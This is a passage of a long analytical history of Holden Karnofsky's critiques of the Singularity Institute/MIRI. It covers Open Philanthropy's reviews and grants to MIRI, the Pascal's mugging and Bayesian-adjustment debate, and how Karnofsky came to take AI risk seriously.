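Before Karnofsky published his post, he showed a draft to Muehlhauser, who generally agreed that each complaint was either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but still without a clear written answer from the institute. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favour and added that he had a good impression of its new leaders. Muehlhauser had joined the staff in September 2011 and become executive director that November. In a comment on the post he listed what had changed since he arrived:

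| | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan with the board's approval |
| Donors | No working database | A comprehensive database |
| Management | Very little supervision, no worklogs | Regular meetings with each employee, shared worklogs |
| Finances | Almost no tracking of project costs; staff ignored the accountant's advice | Cost tracking, fewer accounts, and three or four people checking them |
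| Research | Very few peer-reviewed papers | More due in 2012 than in all previous years combined |
| Introduction to AI risk | Over a million words of essays, or an academic chapter | A plain-language introduction in several languages |

Muehlhauser did not think the list made the institute look great. He said it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

Yudkowsky added that none of this could have happened if donors had waited to see improvements before they gave. Several readers doubted this, and Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that most of the changes cost very little and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running non-profits. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote, blaming a lack of rationality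 instead. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he could not run an organisation. He had hoped other people would do it while he wrote and did research, but they had not managed it either. He said donations had kept the institute going until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director.

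Muehlhauser had the better explanation of why the institute was badly run for a decade. Yudkowsky's explanation of how it survived is also convincing, and it complicates Karnofsky's advice that donors withhold their money. If they had done so in 2010, the institute might never have hired the person who fixed many of the problems Karnofsky complained about. But a donor in 2010 could not have known that such a person would soon arrive, and the same argument would justify giving to almost any mismanaged charity.

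Karnofsky had suggested that donors put the money into a fund for later grants to groups working on existential risk. Muehlhauser thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had donors, staff and experience with an unusually difficult cause. He conceded that a new group would start without the institute's bad reputation.

One reader with long experience of small charities thought the institute's early muddle was quite normal. Another worried that, because the institute had ignored basic advice in a field with plenty of good books, it might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers, a doubt that better bookkeeping could not settle.

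### The 2013 strategy meeting

By October 2013 the institute had become MIRI and had made technical research its main activity, which largely dealt with the complaint about its activities. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of that month's meeting, Muehlhauser says that other groups had taken over strategy research, community-building and rationality training. He thought technical problems would attract cleverer people and more interest from academics, and that trying to solve them would teach MIRI things about the overall danger that it could not learn by reflection alone.

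Karnofsky opened the meeting by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was. He wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or publish results for others, whether the technical problems it had chosen were worth solving, and whether it was attracting the right people.

The answers left much room for doubt. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching a careless AGI project in thirty years' time and giving it results that would make its machine safe. He thought a project had to take safety seriously from the start. Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to AGI would be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, very different from what a safety-minded team would design. So MIRI was knowingly working on a kind of system it did not expect others to build first. Steinhardt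 questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought developers could add safety later if enough technical work had been done on it.

Nobody at the meeting was arguing about donor databases any more. The disagreement was now about the research itself, and it stayed there.

### The 2016 review

In 2016, with AI risk now one of its priorities, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It found MIRI unusually hard to assess, so it asked for five of the best papers or results from the previous 18 months. Its four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered, and the advisers and staff,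 including Karnofsky, then discussed it for a day.

Four of the five pieces dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of π should consider 3 and 5 equally likely, even though the digit is fixed. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows.

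The remaining paper was about reflection, or how a formal system can reason about its own proofs. For example, a program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and that version may need to do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorems prevent such a system from fully proving its own reliability, but it can prove that a slightly weaker system is reliable. In the paper, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote software that builds a chain of such systems of any chosen length, so that a program with *n* levels of trust can approve a successor with *n* − 1.

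This paper was the best received of the five. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the reviewer noted that the paper did not test the method on a real self-updating program. Open Philanthropy's own advisers doubted that the problem would ever matter in practice, because they did not expect future AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems. One of them added that people might build tool AIs instead of agents, so Karnofsky's 2012 idea still had some support.

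Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the five pieces together to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. Comparing that spending with the five pieces is a little unfair, since they were only a sample and Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, but MIRI had chosen them as especially good.

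Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research programme had little potential compared with others it might fund. It was less sure about the programme's potential, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable. But they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten years later, all the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning.

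### Was the review fair?

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that is right, their verdict was weak evidence about the quality of the research. For example, if good research had a 70% chance of failing to impress them and poor research had a 90% chance, a donor who was initially 50% confident that the research was poor should have become only about 56% confident.

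But this defence raises the old complaint about feedback. If experts cannot recognise MIRI's progress, MIRI needs another way to find out whether it is making any. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, offered one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He wrote that the staff chose problems partly by mathematical intuition, which is hard to explain to others. He hoped outsiders could judge those intuitions more easily once MIRI had a longer record of solving problems or failing to.

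Soares accepted a surprising amount of the criticism. One outside reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though he or she warned that this came from a quick look. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for easy results in places that other computer scientists ignored. He also agreed with reviewers that two of the papers were not very interesting on their own. One described a method that respected the logical relationships between statements, so that the probabilities of two statements that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. The other described a method for picking up patterns, such as the even spread of π's digits. The obvious ways of doing these two things conflicted, and trying to combine them had led to MIRI's newest result, logical induction.

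He thought the remaining disagreement came down to two points. MIRI believed it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasoned. It also had more hope that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI people built first.

The advisers were not neutral. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, while Christiano had worked with MIRI and was the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might come from understanding the problem better, since he had spent the longest time on it. The outside academics had less history with MIRI, and most of them were also unimpressed.

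### Why Open Philanthropy gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called strong reservations about the research. It also worried that MIRI's staff had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication and some unprofessional behaviour had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk or afraid of being linked with it.

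Several things outweighed this. Open Philanthropy knew it might be wrong about the research, and few other funders would support work this unusual. It thought MIRI would bring more people into a tiny field and look for flaws that others might miss in standard approaches. MIRI's staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and some were starting work on machine learning.

Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its past work. It had written about value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's objectives to match human values, as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. It had also inspired other researchers whose work Open Philanthropy thought useful.

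In 2012, Karnofsky criticised the staff for writing and building a movement instead of developing AI or theory. Four years later, a group that included him funded MIRI largely because that writing had been influential, though the group remained unconvinced by MIRI's theoretical work.

Open Philanthropy said it could have argued for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose a figure that would signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but did not deserve full funding. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received, and MIRI planned to use it and other donations to double its research team (MIRI 2016).

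### The grants grow and then stop

Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI thoroughly after two. In the event, it increased its support much sooner:

| Year of award | General support for MIRI | Period | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Past influence and possible future value, despite doubts about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive expert review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly |
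| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The combined judgements of the same committee |

The expert review mentioned in the table was of logical induction. Open Philanthropy (2017) did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had never found anyone so well qualified who was so excited by MIRI's technical work. The review was very close to the impressive endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2011, and it made a difference.

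Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, but this did not reverse the earlier verdict. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, and it had become more confident only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

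The later increases are harder to justify from the published reasons. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. When it made the 2019 grant, it said that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. It gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was nearly three times as large. In 2018 MIRI had decided to keep most of its new research private by default, for much the same reason that the institute's representatives gave Karnofsky in 2011. MIRI therefore received its largest grant when outsiders could see the least of its work. Committee members may have known more than they published, but other donors could not check whether they did.

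According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. That implies a budget of roughly $7.3 million a year, compared with about $500,000 in 2011. Open Philanthropy had planned to get $1.46 million of the 2020 grant from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It later ended that partnership, and other funders made up the difference.

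The four grants add up to $14,606,250. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 to help people retrain for work on AI safety, which brings the total to $14,756,250. The EA Forum put the total at over $14.7 million as of July 2022, so Open Philanthropy had apparently given MIRI nothing more by then. These figures leave out money that passed through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate group that studies the future of AI. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) records one such grant of $50,000.

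Open Philanthropy does not explain on its grant pages why its general support for MIRI ended. Open Philanthropy may have lost confidence in the research, or MIRI may have needed less money once it scaled back its plans.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In December 2020, soon after it received that year's grant, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main effort. The failure is strong evidence for Karnofsky's original doubt about whether this team could solve the problem it had set itself. It does not prove Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviewers right, because the failed research was mostly private work, not the papers they had reviewed. The report also shows that MIRI could recognise a failure and say so publicly, which Karnofsky had accused the institute of not doing.

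In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders still thought the technical problem was important, but they thought researchers were very unlikely to solve it before somebody built a superintelligence, so they wanted governments to agree to stop the race. In their 2025 book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development.

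The book answers two of the 2012 complaints better than anything the institute had at the time. It sets out a single argument in plain language, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, praised it as clear and compelling. But a reader can find the warning persuasive without thinking that MIRI was good at research. MIRI also no longer asks donors to fund it mainly in the hope that it can build a Friendly AI or develop the theory for one.

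## Is a tiny chance of preventing extinction reason enough to donate?

Some supporters of the institute thought people should donate to it even if Karnofsky was right about its plans and its staff. In a recorded *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he recalled that when he explained why he disagreed with the institute's strategy, they would reply, "yeah, but if there's even a chance…" They meant that preventing human extinction would do so much good that even a tiny chance of success made the institute the best charity to support.

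In his 2012 post, Karnofsky called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging. In the standard story, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real. The mugger then says he will harm a quadrillion people, which makes the expected harm (the number of people multiplied by the probability) a thousand people. Whatever probability the victim picks, the mugger can name a bigger number. Someone who always acts on such calculations has to pay, although the mugger has offered no evidence.

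Estimates for AI charities could have a similar effect. In a 2009 talk, Anna Salamon of the institute estimated that research on AI risk would save eight lives per dollar, when good aid charities saved about one life per $1,000. A donor who gave her estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right would still expect the research to save eight times as many lives per dollar as aid.

The institute's leaders did not defend this reasoning. Yudkowsky had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" as an example of a mistake. He and Michael Vassar agreed with Karnofsky that "if there's even a chance" was a bad reason to give. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that AI would decide humanity's future, so he did not think the case for donating depended on tiny probabilities. According to Muehlhauser, Salamon no longer thought her estimate was robust. Slate Star Codex reported that people in the AI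 risk movement generally considered the argument shaky and seldom used it.

Some people did rely on the argument Karnofsky criticized, though. Muehlhauser had found a comment by someone who donated because of Salamon's talk, and Yudkowsky had personally asked one advocate to stop using low-probability arguments.

### Adjusting an estimate for its uncertainty

Karnofsky had explained his objection in August 2011 in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He criticized anyone who ranks options by their estimated value without considering how reliable the estimates are. He accused Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities, of doing this with deworming, so his objection was not specific to AI.

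One of his examples was a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under this method, the first restaurant would get 3.97 and the second 4.70.

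Charities don't have reviews to count, so Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for a version based on uncertainty. It starts from a *prior*, which is what the donor expected before seeing the estimate. The prior and the error in the estimate are both normal distributions, or bell curves, and the standard deviation measures how wide each curve is. The donor's new best guess is an average of the prior and the estimate, with each weighted by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard deviation):

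adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Karnofsky used a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which reduces the formula to x ÷ (e² + 1).

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |
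| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

An estimate of 1,000 can therefore be worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on its error. Karnofsky assumed that wilder claims have larger errors. If a claim and its error both become 100 times larger, the weight on the claim falls by a factor of about 10,000, so its adjusted value falls by a factor of about 100. On that assumption, a threat to harm one person would deserve more attention than an equally vague threat to harm a hundred.

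This is a much bigger discount than people usually apply. Someone might allow a 99.99% chance that a claim of 1,000,000 is worthless and still value it at 100. If the error is as large as the claim, Karnofsky's formula gives about 0.000001.

A donor could reduce the discount by gathering more evidence. Averaging a hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, cuts the error to 1 and raises the adjusted value from 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky developed this point in a second GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, and it fits his habit of looking for several unrelated reasons to believe something.

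Karnofsky did not expect donors to put numbers into the formula. He trusted his intuitions more than the mathematics and said he would probably keep his objections even if the mathematics was flawed. Amodei mostly agreed. He commented that maximising expected value was a fine goal but often a poor working method, like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He also doubted he would ever have to choose between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty. The existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroids and nuclear war.

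Muehlhauser had written about a related problem called the "optimizer's curse", in which people who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to choose one they have overestimated. He and Karnofsky therefore both thought donors should discount impressive estimates, but it was difficult to say by how much. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses the curse alongside Karnofsky's post.

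### How much depends on the prior

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, accepted that donors should adjust their estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect that they will probably score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky's prior, a normal distribution, was the wrong kind for a Pascal's mugging. A normal distribution has thin tails, meaning it assigns almost no probability to values far from the average.

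A 2013 Less Wrong post, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, points out that under Karnofsky's prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. The post describes a magic coin that always lands heads if the enormous stakes are real and is otherwise fair. Someone with a prior like Karnofsky's would have to see about 72 heads in a row before a value of 10 seemed as likely as 0. Most people would change their minds much sooner, so their real priors cannot be that extreme.

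The thin tails also conflict with what donors know about charities. Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending on saving lives in rich countries. Under a normal prior, the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* similarly argues that Karnofsky's result requires the real differences between charities to be about as large as the errors in measuring them, which will almost never be true if a few charities are far better than the rest.

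Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior would fit his argument too. This prior is a bell curve for the number of zeros in a charity's value, so it allows for much larger differences between charities. Suppose charities typically vary by a factor of ten, and someone claims that one is a million times as good as normal, give or take a factor of ten. After adjustment, the middle estimate is a thousand times as good as normal. The same method reduces a claim of 100 to 10, so the charity with the bigger claim still ranks higher. But if the claim of a million is uncertain by a factor of a million, the middle estimate falls to about 1.5. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds for extremely uncertain claims, but not for every large one.

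The 2013 post also considers a prior with fatter tails, in which one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A donor could still hope to find one of the best charities, because most of the others would be easy to rule out. The best would save 100 times as many lives as a very good aid charity, so a donor would only have to narrow the list to a hundred candidates for a random pick to be as good, on average, as the aid charity.

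Shulman also made an objection he called the "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a good chance of a very long future, cheap work that protects it is immensely valuable. A prior that practically rules out immensely valuable charities therefore implies that humanity probably has no such future, which would be a very strange thing to conclude from a bell curve about charities.

Asteroid tracking shows that a small probability need not be a mugging. The 2013 post estimates that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, a one-in-a-million chance per century. If such an impact would kill everyone, preventing it for a century saves several thousand living people on average. A programme costing about $100 million had ruled out an imminent impact of this size, at roughly $10,000 a life. That is about ten times the cost of saving a life through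 aid, but the estimate leaves out future generations. The probability is tiny, but people can estimate it from how often such impacts have happened.

Karnofsky answered that every model is a simplification and that nobody had proposed a better one that led to a different conclusion. He also said he had never meant to rule out all charities working on existential risk, only those whose only strong argument was the size of the stakes. He thought his critics overlooked the indirect effects of ordinary good works, which might also have a small chance of improving the far future.

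The 2013 post gives a rough estimate of one such effect. Saving a life in a poor country might bring forward the settlement of space by 25 milliseconds, by helping an economy grow. The post estimates that even a full year's delay would be about as bad as a one-in-several-billion chance of extinction, so this benefit is negligible. Growth could also make people better or worse at handling dangerous technology, and nobody knows how large that effect is. In response, the post argues that it would be quite a coincidence if the best way to save lives now were also the best way to prevent extinction.

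The critics had the stronger mathematical argument. Karnofsky's most striking result depended on a prior that few people would accept once they saw what it implied. But he could reject the claim that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is reason enough to donate using only a weaker point, that adding zeros to a made-up number is not evidence. The institute's leaders agreed with him on that point.

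### What Karnofsky told the institute's leaders

In January 2014 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky to find out what he thought about existential risk. Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would have to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky answered, "Less than Good Ventures has." He called existential risks "a great opportunity" and said they had nowhere near enough funding.

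He objected to the way many people had reached the same conclusion, often by relying on Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that the future could contain so many lives that a utilitarian should above all try to minimise existential risk. Karnofsky complained that the essay did not account for how much other people were already doing about such risks. Yudkowsky reread it over lunch and found nothing wrong with it, but wished it had included a caveat that charities focused on existential risk might not be the best way to reduce it. They also agreed that people should not go from "I have no idea whether this will happen" to "so the chance must be at least one in a thousand".

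They disagreed about how to choose between different views of the world. One of Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell thought their work would have no effect on the far future and that they should relieve suffering now. Karnofsky gave this view and the case for the far future closer to equal weight, even though far more lives were at stake in the far future. He did not want "wild guess speculative stuff" to outweigh an equally plausible view just because it involved a bigger number.

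Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has a one-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. If 100,000 people each ignore the small risk and buy a ticket, they gain $100,000 in total and cost other people an expected $1 million. Karnofsky said he treated robust probabilities differently from non-robust ones, and would base a decision on a very large number if he understood where it came from.

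This deals with the lottery, because everyone knows the odds. It is less helpful with AI, because there is no record of past cases, so Karnofsky had to judge for himself when an estimate was robust enough. Yudkowsky worried that the same attitude could justify giving to a local symphony orchestra. Karnofsky conceded that somebody with different experiences might reason as he did and choose the symphony, and he wasn't completely sure that person would be wrong. But he thought the evidence for helping people in Africa was much better than the evidence about the far future, which relied heavily on thought experiments. He was candid, but he gave other donors little they could check.

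He also doubted that the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of people in it. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. He would very much like to clean off the dirt, but making the painting larger might add less and less value. Even if he accepted that the far future mattered most, he expected to change his priorities only somewhat, by giving more attention to AI.

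Much of the disagreement, though, was about AI. Karnofsky said that AGI was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing" if it happened. Yudkowsky asked whether their different expectations about AI could explain the whole dispute, and Karnofsky thought that was possible. If so, new evidence about AI could change his mind without changing his views on tiny probabilities.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

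Five months later, Karnofsky named the two ways of deciding in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). According to *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, a *sequence thinker* builds a single model of the world, makes a best guess about each question in it, and accepts whatever follows. A *cluster thinker* considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against one another, allowing for each one's uncertainty.

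His example was a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds of eventually settling space. A sequence thinker might multiply the number of future people by the chance that the research helps, and get a figure so large that no benefit from the vaccines could outweigh it. A cluster thinker would treat that calculation as one perspective. Others might be that donors usually do better with projects they can check, and that similar plans have turned out badly before.

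Cluster thinking limits how much any uncertain perspective can affect the decision. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Cluster thinking also doesn't require a bell curve, so it avoids the main objection to the 2011 post.

Cluster thinkers will be slow to notice if some causes really are thousands of times better than others. Their answer can also depend on how they divide up the perspectives. Someone who counts "we can measure it", "it has worked before" and "experts support it" separately gives vaccines three votes, while someone who treats them as one perspective gives vaccines one. Sequence thinking at least makes a person's assumptions easy to see and criticise.

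Karnofsky could use cluster thinking and still support work on AI. If he came to think that the danger was real, that few people were working on it and that useful projects existed, the work would look worthwhile from several perspectives at once.

### From muggings to hits

In a 2016 document published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that for some time he had thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of the institute's supporters. He learned from the 2014 conversation and others that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute rarely argued from tiny probabilities. He wrote that they generally expected to give positive reasons for thinking their key scenarios fairly likely, though this might mean only "at least 1%" or "at least 10%".

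He kept the principle and still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. He also still endorsed most of what he had said in 2014, and rejected the claim that people who care about future generations cannot rationally donate to GiveWell's top charities. But his view of the probabilities had changed. By early 2015 he believed that value alignment was a real risk, and in 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He had also become more open to simple arguments with strange conclusions, so he may not have applied the principle as strictly as before.

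In 2016 Karnofsky also described Open Philanthropy's approach as "hits-based giving". A funder supports many risky projects and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures, as investors in start-ups do. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit was high enough. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because Karnofsky had believed since 2007 that a few projects have far more impact than the rest. At the time, though, he thought that estimating the number of lives a project might save was little help in finding them.

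Making grants with a 10% chance of success is very different from giving in to a Pascal's mugging. A funder that makes 50 such grants, all independent, has about a 99.5% chance of at least one success and can expect to learn from its successes. If each grant had a one-in-a-billion chance instead, the chance of at least one success would be about one in 20 million.

Grants for AI safety fit this picture less well, because they would all fail together if the danger turned out to be imaginary. If one of them helps prevent a disaster, nobody may ever know. The chance that a particular grant makes the difference can also be very small even when the danger is not. For example, if there were a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a one-in-10,000 chance that a given grant would prevent it, the grant would have a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Voters face similar odds, but most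 people don't consider voting a Pascal's mugging, because they know that elections happen and that votes decide them. A donor to AI safety needs comparable reasons to believe that the danger is real and that the work could reduce it.

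## What changed Karnofsky's mind between 2012 and 2015?

Between 2012 and 2015, Karnofsky changed his mind mostly about AI researchers. He had assumed that they ignored the institute's warnings for good reasons, but he came to believe that most of them had hardly thought about the subject. He described the change in the long document he released through Open Philanthropy in 2016, which depends a good deal on his memory. Interview notes, blog posts and grant write-ups from the time support most of his account, but he had some of the evidence earlier than the document suggests.

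### What silence meant in 2012

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the most important question in his mind was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about AI risk. In 2012 he believed that more important topics were more likely to have a community of people with deep knowledge and the credentials to prove it. By that reasoning, if machines might wipe out humanity, someone in computer science should be an authority on the risk. The institute's staff did not look like such authorities, and the people who did had not endorsed its arguments. He concluded that the real experts probably had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them.

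Tool AI was Karnofsky's best guess at what the counterarguments were. He had therefore come to rely on it both as a criticism of the institute's plans and as an explanation for why experts said nothing about those plans. If experts turned out not to think in terms of tools and agents, he would need another explanation.

In the 2012 post, Karnofsky complained only that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. The theory that experts had an unspoken rebuttal comes from his later account.

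People often take experts' lack of concern as a sign that something is safe, and they are usually right. If no engineer is worried about a bridge, the most likely reason is that engineers have checked it. But the inference depends on someone having the job of checking, and Karnofsky barely knew the AI research profession and had little idea whether anyone in it had that job. In June 2010 he told readers of the GiveWell blog that everything he knew about the issue came from two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to Michael Vassar.

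### Meeting the researchers in 2013

That began to change when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. He gathered from them that their colleagues were largely uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

This was second-hand evidence from a small circle, but it bore directly on his question, because a researcher who keeps quiet out of embarrassment may have no rebuttal. The evidence did not show whether the danger was real, and his view of AI itself had apparently changed less. In January 2014 he still told Yudkowsky that AGI would very probably turn out to be a good thing.

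### Three interviews

GiveWell began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk that same month, a brief look to help decide whether a cause deserved more research. Its staff already knew the arguments for worrying, so they concentrated on why mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to those arguments. They published notes from interviews with three senior researchers. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, took part in all three, and Jacob Steinhardt joined him for two. The notes do not list Karnofsky as a participant in any of the interviews.

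Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, told GiveWell that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years (*A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, 2014). He considered computer viruses and disputes over privacy more serious. Criminals profit from better viruses, he said, whereas researchers have few incentives to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run. His own system learned language by passively reading, and there was interest in letting such systems send emails or host web pages. If they became sophisticated enough, people might no longer understand what they were doing or why.

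Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, thought the risks needed attention immediately. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) also records his explanation for his colleagues' silence:

- They associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials.
- They were invested in the benefits of AI and sometimes heard talk of risk as an attack on their field.
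- Time spent on distant risks was time away from their current projects.
- The field was large and fragmented, with no single body to set guidelines.

Russell added that nobody had a technical framework for studying the problem rigorously. If he was right, the experts whose silence Karnofsky had noted had social and practical reasons for saying nothing, none of which suggest that AI is safe.

In April Berger spoke to Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. One of his reasons, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), was that learning systems run out of memory. CALO, a software assistant he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week. He also doubted that companies had much incentive to build a general intelligence, since they gain most by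 automating what machines do better than people.

When asked, experts did offer counterarguments, but these were short answers from people who had not studied the question. Mitchell's point about incentives does not cover accidents, which he thought possible. Dietterich's point about memory described the machines of the time, and storage capacity grows. Dietterich also doubted that AI researchers were especially well placed to judge safety. He compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who might not have known whether people would use it to break the land speed record or to build bombers.

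Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had not seen any AI researchers use arguments like his distinction between tools and agents in the debate over Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That may be true of the debate, but the notes show that both Russell and Dietterich had made related points to GiveWell beforehand. Dietterich said that most researchers build specific tools for specific purposes, and that there is less to gain from giving a machine autonomy over slow decisions. Russell distinguished agents from "theorem-provers", which only judge whether statements are true, and considered agents riskier. But he said that a superintelligent theorem-prover would still be dangerous, and that the key question would be who was allowed to have one.

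### The guess of June 2014

By late June, Karnofsky was already leaning towards working on AI. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) ranked AI third among the risks he would choose, after biosecurity and geoengineering, and expected to spend less on it than on either of them. He reported that staff disagreed about it. He was inclined to defer to most experts, who did not seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. But he had not seen any credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment supporting that view, and thought it might be worth paying for one even if it concluded that most researchers were right.

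Karnofsky added a note saying that he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He wrote that the lack of activity could mean either that researchers were justifiably confident that nobody needed to act yet, or that nobody was acting even though it might well help. He guessed that the second was true, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

He quoted this guess in 2016 but left out an argument from the same note. He had agreed that expert opinion was a reason to think little useful work could be done yet, but wrote that the stakes justified work on AI "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". So he did not need to settle what the experts thought before supporting the cause. The note also shows that he had largely given up his 2012 explanation before *Superintelligence* came out that summer, so the book's reception strengthened a view he already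 held.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

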